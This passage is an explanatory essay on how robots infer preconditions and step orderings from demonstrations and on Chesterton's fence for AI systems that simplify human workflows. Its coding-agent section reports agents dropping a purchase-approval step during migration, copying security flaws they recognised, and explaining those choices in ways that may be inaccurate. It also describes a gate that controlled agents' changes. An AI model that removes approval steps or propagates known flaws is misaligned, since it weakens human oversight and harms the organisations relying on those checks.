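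This works well when irrelevant facts vary a lot between scenes. An irrelevant fact that is true in half of all scenes has only a 3% chance of being true in all five of five demonstrations. One that is true in 90% of scenes has a 59% chance, and it takes 29 demonstrations to bring that below 5%. The number of facts matters too. Pardowitz and colleagues' system recorded about 250 to 300 features for tasks with three to five objects. If 250 of these were irrelevant and each was true half the time, about eight would still be true in all five demonstrations.

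For measured quantities such as distances, Abdo and colleagues look for features that vary little between demonstrations. They taught a PR2, a two-armed robot, by moving its arms through each action, and designed the method for about ten demonstrations per action. If an object is always in about the same place relative to another when the action begins, the robot treats that position as a precondition and later accepts a difference of up to 3 cm. The method compares only the beginning and end of each action, so it would not list "keep the cup upright" as a condition if that mattered only during the movement. The robot might still keep the cup upright, because it also stores the path of the movement.

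A false precondition makes the robot wait for conditions it doesn't need or perform useless steps. Dropping a true one can ruin the result, and a single careless demonstration is enough to make the robot drop it. Suppose the technician forgets to wipe a dirty lens in 5% of demonstrations and nobody notices that the reading is wrong. The chance that this happens at least once is 23% in five demonstrations and 64% in 20. Each extra demonstration helps remove false preconditions but also adds a chance of removing a true one by mistake.

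The robot can also miss a condition that held every time. In another part of Silver and colleagues' example, the robot twice puts an object away while a green object is present. The learner leaves the green object out of the preconditions because it neither changed nor took part in the action. This is usually sensible, but if the green object were a light showing that a cupboard was unlocked, the robot would have missed a real precondition. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their method for learning preconditions can't represent an object that influences an action but doesn't itself change. A newly invented predicate can sometimes make up for this.

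### Which steps must come first

Early work on generalising from several demonstrations mostly looked for what they had in common. Nicolescu and Mataric taught navigation tasks to a wheeled robot. According to Pardowitz and colleagues, the robot mainly learned the longest sequence of behaviours that all the demonstrations shared. In *Natural Methods for Robot Task Learning*, Nicolescu and Mataric also had the robot practise under supervision, so the teacher could give feedback or demonstrate the task again.

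Pardowitz and colleagues describe another early system, by Chen and Zelinsky, that learned to fit a spindle into its supports from five demonstrations and discarded any action that did not appear in all of them. This removes a demonstrator's fumbles, but it also removes steps that are needed only sometimes. If half the lenses are dusty and the technician wipes only those, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five demonstrations will include no wipe. A robot that keeps only the steps common to all five would then never wipe a lens. A robot that can tell whether a lens is clean would find that the lens was clean before every reading, and would wipe it when necessary.

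Table-setting became a popular test because some of its steps have a required order and others don't. A soup plate goes on top of a dinner plate, but the fork can be placed before or after either plate. In *Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Ekvall and Kragic (2008) had a robot learn such constraints gradually from demonstrations, then use them to choose a strategy for a new task.

Pardowitz and colleagues' robot started with faithful copying, assuming that the whole order of the first demonstration was required. After each new demonstration, it kept only the orderings that had held every time. In their experiment, a person laid a plate, a fork and a cup four times. The first two demonstrations used the same order, so the robot kept it. In the third, the fork came before the plate, and in the fourth the cup came first, then the fork and the plate. The robot concluded that it could do the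 three steps in any order.

If two steps are independent and the teacher chooses their order at random, they will come in the same order in all five demonstrations about 6% of the time. Ten independent steps form 45 pairs, so the robot would learn about three false orderings on average. If the teacher uses the same order 90% of the time out of habit, the chance of a false ordering for that pair rises to 59%. A false ordering may only stop the robot from choosing a quicker sequence. The robot can make a more serious mistake when the order matters only occasionally, because one demonstration that succeeds by chance in the wrong order will remove the constraint.

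### Learning operators and inventing predicates

More recent systems store each step as an operator, which combines its preconditions and effects with the program that moves the robot. *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOFT, a method that learns operators from examples. These operators leave out some information about the world, so a planner uses them to propose a sequence of steps, then tries out grips and positions in a simulator. If it can't make the sequence work, it proposes another.

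LOFT needs an engineer to supply the predicates. The 2022 method by Silver and colleagues starts with only those needed to state the goal and invents the rest from 50 to 200 demonstrations. In a block-stacking task, the robot begins with predicates for a block being on the table or on another block, but none for holding a block. It therefore can't represent that a block must be held before it is stacked, and the planner proposes stacking blocks without picking them up, a wrongful omission caused entirely by the missing predicate. The method then adds predicates that roughly mean "holding", "nothing above" and "hand empty", and the planner succeeds.

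To find out that something is missing, the method compares its plans with the demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so a plan with fewer steps looks suspicious, because the demonstrator would probably have used it if it worked. The method estimates the chance that a plan will work as

(1 − ε) × ε^d,

where d is the difference in length between the plan and the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. A plan that is one step shorter therefore gets a chance of about one in 100,000. The method chooses predicates that steer the planner away from such plans and keep planning fast.

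The same reasoning lets a constraint learner infer from a detour that something is forbidden, and it could preserve a step that nobody understands, whether or not the step is useful. But the method can invent predicates only from the features it records, so it can discover that a clean lens matters only if those features include the state of the lens.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the predicates are given, but their operators leave out changes that the plan doesn't need. In one task, a robot has to collect books from around a living room and put them on a shelf. When it moves within reach of one book, it often happens to come within reach of several others. An operator that predicted all these changes would fit only that arrangement of books, so their operator predicts only that the robot can reach the book it is about to pick up.

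The table shows how often the two methods solved new tasks in simulation, with more objects than in the demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrations | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (Silver and colleagues, 2022) | 50–200 | 98.4% | 3.2% with goal predicates only |
| Washing, drying and painting objects (Silver and colleagues, 2022) | 50–200 | 100% | 0% with goal predicates only |
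| Painting among clutter (Kumar and colleagues) | Up to 50 | 99.2% | 4.6% for the best other method |
| Collecting cans (Kumar and colleagues) | 10 | 77% | 1% for the best other method |
| Sorting books (Kumar and colleagues) | 10 | 69% | 0% for every other method |

The first two rows show how much the results depend on vocabulary. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that their approach would be unlikely to do better than behavioural cloning if the predicates were random or meaningless. A robot without the predicates to describe a task properly may therefore do just as well by copying.

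These success rates don't show how the methods would handle a step with a hidden effect. In the block-stacking task, a plan that leaves out a necessary step fails in the simulator, so the planner tries another. But leaving out the technician's wipe would lower the success rate only if the researchers checked whether the readings were correct.

*Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (Bora and Ugur, 2026) speeds up LOFT by joining pairs of steps in which the first creates a condition that the second uses up, such as picking up a block and stacking it. In the hardest test, a simulated robot had to pick up, chop, cook and plate six to eight ingredients. The new system could do this, while LOFT found no plan even without a time limit. On the other tasks, the new system planned up to 4.6 times as fast as LOFT.

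Part of the gain came from deleting every predicate that appears in no learned operator. This saves time, but the robot stops checking facts whose importance it has not yet discovered. LOFT also discards effects that seem too improbable, so a step that makes a difference once in a hundred runs could end up with no recorded effect, even if the robot has a predicate for that difference.

### Borrowing a vocabulary

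A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, can generate predicates that an engineer has not thought of. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave such a model images from human demonstrations and the names of the actions and objects. The model generated predicates such as "no objects on top of the table" and labeled each one true or false based on the images. A search then kept the predicates that helped with planning.

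For a cleaning task, Athalye and colleagues used six demonstrations of people wiping a table or throwing something away. A four-legged robot with an arm then had to wipe a table in a different room and put the eraser away. The eraser was in a bin, so the robot had to empty the bin first, and no demonstration had shown the whole sequence. In three simulated settings, the method had the highest success rates on new problems of any method tested.

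*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also uses a language model to propose predicates, then narrows down the list. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) describes another way to invent predicates from demonstrations. Both papers warn that planning can become impractically slow with too few predicates. Engineers can take that slowness as a sign that something is missing, but they get no such sign when a robot doesn't know about dirty lenses, because its plan is shorter and easier to find.

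A vision-language model given the action name "wipe the lens" might well propose "the lens is clean". But it can't determine from a picture whether flour contains cyanide. When the model outputs "unknown", Athalye and colleagues' system records the fact as false, so the system may fail to learn a precondition that the camera can't see, even when that precondition has been proposed.

The model's mistakes cause a similar problem. If it recognises a necessary fact 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of recording that fact as true in all ten demonstrations. Athalye and colleagues therefore use a rule that tolerates some noise. Suppose such a rule keeps any fact recorded as true in at least eight out of ten demonstrations. It would then keep the necessary fact 93% of the time, but it would be just as likely to keep an irrelevant fact that the model records as true in 90% of scenes.

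### Checking whether a condition matters

Robots and their teachers have four main ways to correct these mistakes, each with its own costs and blind spots:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations | The teacher's time | Conditions that nobody thinks to vary, and facts the robot can't record |
| Failed attempts | Breakages, wasted materials and many trials | Failures that are rare, delayed or invisible |
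| Asking the teacher | Interruptions | Anything the teacher doesn't know or the robot doesn't ask about |
| Leaving steps out in simulation | Building an accurate simulator | Effects that the simulator leaves out |

Varied demonstrations are good at ruling out false preconditions. A teacher who uses cups of several colours quickly shows that colour doesn't matter. But if every demonstration succeeds, the robot never sees what happens when a necessary condition is missing.

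Failed attempts provide that evidence. LOFT gets most of this evidence by taking random actions from situations that occurred in the demonstrations. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, LOFT solved none of the ordinary painting tasks when it learned from demonstrations alone, and 98% when it also had 2,500 examples from exploration. With clutter, it solved none in either case. Kumar and colleagues could not collect such examples for the household tasks because the simulation was too large and complex. Exploration can also miss rare accidents.

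Abdo and colleagues' robot asks its teacher for help when a scene contradicts a precondition it has learned. If the teacher confirms that the action will still work, the robot removes every precondition that the scene contradicts. This method requires few questions, but it depends on the teacher's understanding. Sylvia might have insisted that a ham needs trimming. The technician might truthfully confirm that the robot can take a reading through a dusty lens, even though the reading could be wrong. The robot also asks only about conditions it has recorded, so it would never ask about a step that seemed to do nothing.

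Teachers can also volunteer information. In work by Pardowitz and colleagues, a demonstrator laying a table described where each object was going, and the robot gave more weight to the relations mentioned. The researchers note that people may not mention what seems obvious to them. In *Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations*, Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues let users correct a robot with a further demonstration, which can change the structure of the task it has learned, but someone must first notice that something is wrong.

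Simulation makes it easy to test whether a step matters by leaving it out. Abdo and colleagues describe a system by Jäkel and colleagues that used a simulator to eliminate irrelevant constraints. A computer could also try many combinations of steps, which would be impractical in a real kitchen. But in a simulator without dust, wiping the lens would make no difference, and the engineer might then remove the step with more confidence than before. Willibald and Lee note that tasks involving contact and force are hard to simulate accurately, so the test could also give the wrong result for a step with a fairly ordinary physical effect.

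A robot could instead keep any step with no recorded effect and mark it as unexplained. In the technician's round, a wipe always subtracts one point and adds five if it matters, so the robot should keep it if the chance that it matters is above 20%. The engineer could then leave out the wipe at a few sensors and compare their readings with those from a trusted instrument.

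## Chesterton's fence and AI systems that simplify human work

An engineer who keeps an unexplained wipe until somebody has tested it follows advice that the English writer G. K. Chesterton gave in 1929. In "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of his book *The Thing*, he imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. If he comes back and can say what the fence is for, the second reformer may let him destroy it.

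Chesterton was defending the family against critics who, in his view, attacked it without asking why it existed. He did not claim that every old institution deserves to stay. Somebody who has studied how one arose may conclude that its purposes were bad, have become bad or no longer apply. The Alignment Forum's *Chesterton's fence*, a glossary entry on a website for AI safety research, gives the general principle that nobody should make a reform before understanding the reasoning behind the existing arrangement. The argument has three steps:

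1. People seldom build and keep something like a fence without a reason.
2. Failing to see the reason is only weak evidence that there is none.
3. So anyone who wants to remove the fence must first explain it.

### Testing the three steps

Chesterton supports the first step by pointing out that fences don't grow and sleepwalkers don't build them. That is a good argument that somebody once had a reason, but the reason may no longer apply, as happened with Sylvia's ham. A practice can also be useful for a reason nobody had in mind, as may be true of letting manioc stand.

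Something's survival is better evidence that people want it when keeping it takes effort. A fence rots unless somebody mends it, so a sound fence suggests that somebody still wants it, or at least that mending it has become a habit. A line of code stays in a program until somebody deletes it, so its presence is much weaker evidence that anyone wants it.

The second step depends on how hard the person has looked. Suppose half the steps in a procedure matter, and a newcomer who glances at them sees no reason for 70% of the steps that matter and 95% of those that don't. Seeing no reason for a step then lowers the probability that it matters from 50% to 42%. If the newcomer had searched well enough to find the reason for 90% of the steps that matter, finding no reason for a step would lower it to about 10%. This supports Chesterton's advice to go and think, but only where thinking or searching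 could find the answer. An eighteenth-century miller, for example, could have thought about alkali for years without discovering niacin.

The third step causes trouble when nobody can recover the reason for a practice. Taken strictly, it protects a useless practice forever, because one that never had a purpose has none to explain. It also lets people remove a useful practice once they have a plausible but wrong explanation. The Patheos blog post *Chesterton's Fence* uses cassava to show that trying to see the use of a practice can mislead. A cook who thought the final wait was for flavour, and didn't know about the cyanide, would have met Chesterton's condition for removing it. The post recommends keeping a practice when it is hard to decide, which would have preserved bloodletting as well as the cassava wait.

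Commenters on Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post *[Stub] The problem with Chesterton's Fence* argue over whether removing old fences is itself an established practice. If it is, the principle would seem to protect that practice as well as the fences. One commenter replies that the principle only requires people to find out why something is there before removing it, and does not imply that old customs are more likely to be right. This weaker version is easier to defend. Under it, ignorance is a reason to investigate, and if the investigation fails, the keep-or-drop rule still applies.

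### A second sign-off

Suppose a company asks an AI system to speed up its payments to suppliers. Two managers have to approve each large payment, and the second approval costs £5 in the manager's time. The company makes 500 such payments a year. One in 2,000 contains an error that only the second manager would catch, such as a forged change to a supplier's bank details, and each of these errors would cost the company £40,000 if missed.

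The second approval therefore costs £2,500 a year and prevents an average loss of £10,000 a year. But there is a 78% chance that the second manager stopped no payments last year, and a 47% chance that they stopped none in the last three years. In that case, the AI system will find in the records a step that delayed every payment and never changed the outcome. If it removes the step, there is again a 78% chance that the first year passes without a loss, so the change will probably look like a success.

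Showing that the step is not worth its cost would take a much longer record. The approval pays for itself if it stops one payment in 8,000. Finding no errors in 500 payments is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as one in 170. Ruling out a rate of one in 8,000 would take about 24,000 error-free payments, or 48 years of payments at this company.

The records may also miss what the second manager does. If she spots a wrong digit and phones her colleague, who corrects the form, the file shows two approvals and no rejection. Knowing that two people will check an invoice may deter an employee from forging it, and the records won't show that either.

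An AI system can repeat the same mistake in many places. If it removed the second approval at 1,000 companies like this one, they would together save £2.5 million a year and lose £10 million to about 250 bad payments. Nearly 780 of the companies would see no loss in the first year. But pooling the companies' records before removing the step would provide plenty of evidence, because they would cover half a million payments a year and include about five bad ones a week that the second approval had caught.

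### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Chesterton infers from a standing fence that there was a reason for it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that makes a similar inference. In the paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Somebody who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it, so the robot infers that she does care.

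Constraint inference relies on seeing the expert take a detour, but this robot sees only the room as Alice left it. It has to consider every past that could have led there. For a possible reward θ, the probability of the robot's starting state, s₀, is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ),

where the sum covers all the sequences of states and actions that end in s₀. The algorithm assumes that Alice seeks reward while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible, and looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely. It then adds this inferred reward to the one in the robot's instructions.

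Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and could always choose between two equally short paths, one of them through the vase. The vase would have had a one in 1,024 chance of surviving if she didn't care about it, and would almost certainly have survived if she did. The intact vase therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 1,000 to one. If neither path goes near the vase, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

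Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two methods that penalise change, in small simulated rooms. All three avoided the vase in Alice's way. In a room with a moving toy train, one of the change-penalising methods broke the train to keep it in place. In another test, the train needed a new battery, but the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. One of the two spare batteries was already gone and the train was running, so the new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted to keep it running and delivered the remaining battery. Both change-penalising methods treated using the battery as an unwanted side effect and failed the task. A robot that tries to leave everything as it is can therefore hinder changes people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, note that people ask for chores because they want their houses changed, although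 most possible changes would be unwelcome.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice would never have broken it, so the intact vase was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. The methods that penalise change avoided it. The failure occurs when the robot knows where Alice started. If it doesn't, it also considers pasts in which she might have broken the vase. An AI system that finds a new route through a workflow could likewise cause damage that people never had to avoid.

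The inference also works only if the state keeps traces of the past. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet. In Alice's room, the carpets look the same whether or not she walks on them, so little can be inferred from them. The payment files in the sign-off example have the same problem, because a corrected digit or an abandoned fraud leaves no mark.

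Shah and colleagues assume that the robot has an accurate model of how its actions change the world, and they give it the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases. A learner facing an opaque procedure may have neither the model nor the features.

### How coding agents treat existing code

Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit software with little supervision. Their work is fairly easy to check, because researchers can compare the program before and after. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had an agent use a modern language to rewrite 12 features of a program for managing shopping malls. Before the migration, Alves, who maintains the old program, listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new version should preserve.

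The agent reproduced 231 of them, a fidelity of 70%. Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and six were rules or operations it implemented wrongly. It preserved 92% of the items in simple features but only 47% in the two most complex. The old purchasing feature could email the managers responsible for approving a request, which then stayed pending until they acted. The new version created the request without contacting anyone or waiting for approval.

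This closely resembles the sign-off example, except that Alves and colleagues had told the agent to migrate the software, not to simplify it. The agent could read the old code and seems to have overlooked the approval step, since nothing suggests that it judged the step useless. Many of the other lost rules were in input forms or optional settings, away from the main logic. A second reviewer agreed with Alves on 149 of the 160 business rules, so the scoring seems sound, but the study covers only one company's software and one attempt at each feature.

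In other conditions, agents copy almost everything. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add functions to a small web application. Each task allowed two styles that worked equally well, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When the application contained no examples, all four agents preferred the same style. When all the existing code used the other style and the agents were told to follow its conventions, they did so in 359 of 360 trials. When the examples conflicted, agents nearly always followed the files that dealt with the same kind of item as the new function.

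The two studies may be compatible, because Zhu and colleagues' agents copied patterns from the files closest to their work, while many of the rules that Alves and colleagues' agent lost were scattered elsewhere. Agents may preserve what is prominent, whether or not it matters. Neither study tests this directly, and Zhu and colleagues looked only at style.

Copying existing code can also be dangerous. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every agent tested reproduced security flaws from the code around it, and warnings against copying bugs did not solve the problem. On average, the agents recognised the flaws they had introduced in 69.9% of later reviews, and they attributed their choices to existing code in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may be inaccurate, but the reviews show that the agents often copied flaws they knew enough to avoid.

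The harm from an omission can also take time to appear. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that updated a scheduling program for a new version of Python. The human developers' version of the update defined certain names for the whole program, but the agent's did not. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later, the developers added code that relied on those names. When an agent then took on an unrelated task, eight of ten tests failed in the version built on the earlier agent's work.

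None of these four studies tested agents on shortening a procedure that people carry out. They show that agents lose unexplained steps and copy bad ones, but they don't measure how often an agent would remove a sign-off to save time.

### Fences that nobody had a reason to build

Some developers complain that agents preserve too much existing code. In *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, the blogger subjunct describes agents that add support for an "old" feature that the developer wrote the day before and is trying to replace. Because agents rarely know why anything is there, subjunct argues, each one preserves the restrictions that earlier ones added, and the code soon has to work around many rules that don't matter.

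*Chesterton's Fence is no more*, another developer's blog post, gives the example of a function that tries a database request up to five times, waiting longer after each failure. An experienced programmer might assume that somebody added the retries after an outage, but a language model had written them for a simple request that didn't need them. This undermines Chesterton's first step, because there was no past problem for a later reader to discover. The post proposes treating any behaviour without a test as removable. That would clear away a lot of pointless code, but it could also remove behaviour that matters. In the scheduling program, the missing names mattered even though the tests at the time did not detect their absence.

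These are individual accounts, but larger-scale evidence also suggests that people and agents keep instructions after losing the reasons for them. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied the files of standing instructions that developers write for coding agents, tracking 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Only 0.9% of instructions had a recorded reason. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually, and wholesale rewrites accounted for about two thirds of all removals.

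Chakrabarti proposes that people forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to remove it. Testing can't easily replace the lost reason, because instructions can back each other up and the median file has 39 of them, which gives about 550 billion possible combinations. The pattern of deletions fits this explanation better than the alternatives Chakrabarti tested, although it can't prove what people remembered.

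Removing a step can be right even for someone who takes Chesterton seriously. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Tax on the Happy Path*, describes building an automatic gate to control changes made by AI agents. Each change needed a file stating which parts of the program it could touch, and riskier changes also needed proof that certain tests had passed. Whenever the main program changed, the proof expired and the tests had to run again, sometimes five or six times for one piece of work. Over 100 runs, the gate blocked four changes, all of which the ordinary tests also blocked, so Meiklejohn removed it.

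After a clean record of 100 runs, about a week's work, the gate could still be uniquely useful in up to 3% of runs. The agents may also have stayed within their declared limits because the gate was there. But Meiklejohn had built the gate and knew exactly what it was for, the burden it imposed was high and grew with the pace of work, and the other tests remained. Meiklejohn also kept the scripts and past records, which would make it easier to restore the gate or study what it had done.

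### Before removing a step

Four practical rules follow from this, and each would give the company with two approvals a different kind of evidence:

| Rule | What the company would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Talk to both managers and the auditors | Reasons that everybody has forgotten |
| Search the history | Look for the incident that led to the second approval | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
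| Try a reversible removal | Suspend the step for three months | Rare errors |
| Monitor for delayed harm | Check payments against suppliers' statements | Harm that nobody thought to measure |

Asking takes little effort and would quickly uncover the phone calls that the files leave out. Searching suits an AI system, which can read years of emails and meeting notes in minutes. Wikipedia's *Chesterton's fence*, a page of advice for the encyclopedia's editors, recommends researching the history of anything that seems useless before proposing to delete it. But if other organisations record reasons as rarely as the developers in Chakrabarti's study, the search will often find nothing, and that will be only weak evidence that no reason existed.

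A short trial without the second approval would reveal little about rare errors, though it seems safer than permanent removal. The company would make about 125 large payments in three months, with a 94% chance that none contained an error that only the second manager would catch. It could learn more by planting fake errors while both approvals were in place, then counting how many got past the first manager and how many of those the second one stopped. This would measure how well the second approval catches errors, but not how often real errors occur or how many people the approval deters.

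Monitoring limits the damage if the step turns out to matter, provided somebody decides in advance what to look for. *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier* (2026), an opinion piece, describes how the UK's Covid testing data once passed through a spreadsheet that reached its maximum number of rows. For a time, new test results went uncounted and nobody noticed. The spreadsheet had made somebody's job easier, but the harm appeared in national figures that this person may never have had to check.

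How much of this to require depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours judgement over strict rules, but favours clear rules where errors are severe enough to make predictability critical. On that reasoning, an agent could remove a redundant retry function without asking if a developer can easily restore it, but would need a person's permission to remove an approval step for payments that nobody can recover.

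People can also make later removals easier by recording why they add a step, and they can do this for an agent in its instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' study, agents produced working code in a new style in 59 of 60 trials when a written statement said that style took priority, compared with 38 of 60 when they saw only an example. Chakrabarti tested recorded reasons in simulated tasks where AI systems repeatedly revised a set of instructions. After 51 rounds, the sets without recorded reasons were more than three times as large as the reference set, while those with reasons were only 1.4% larger. Both kinds of set met about 44% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions brought no benefit.
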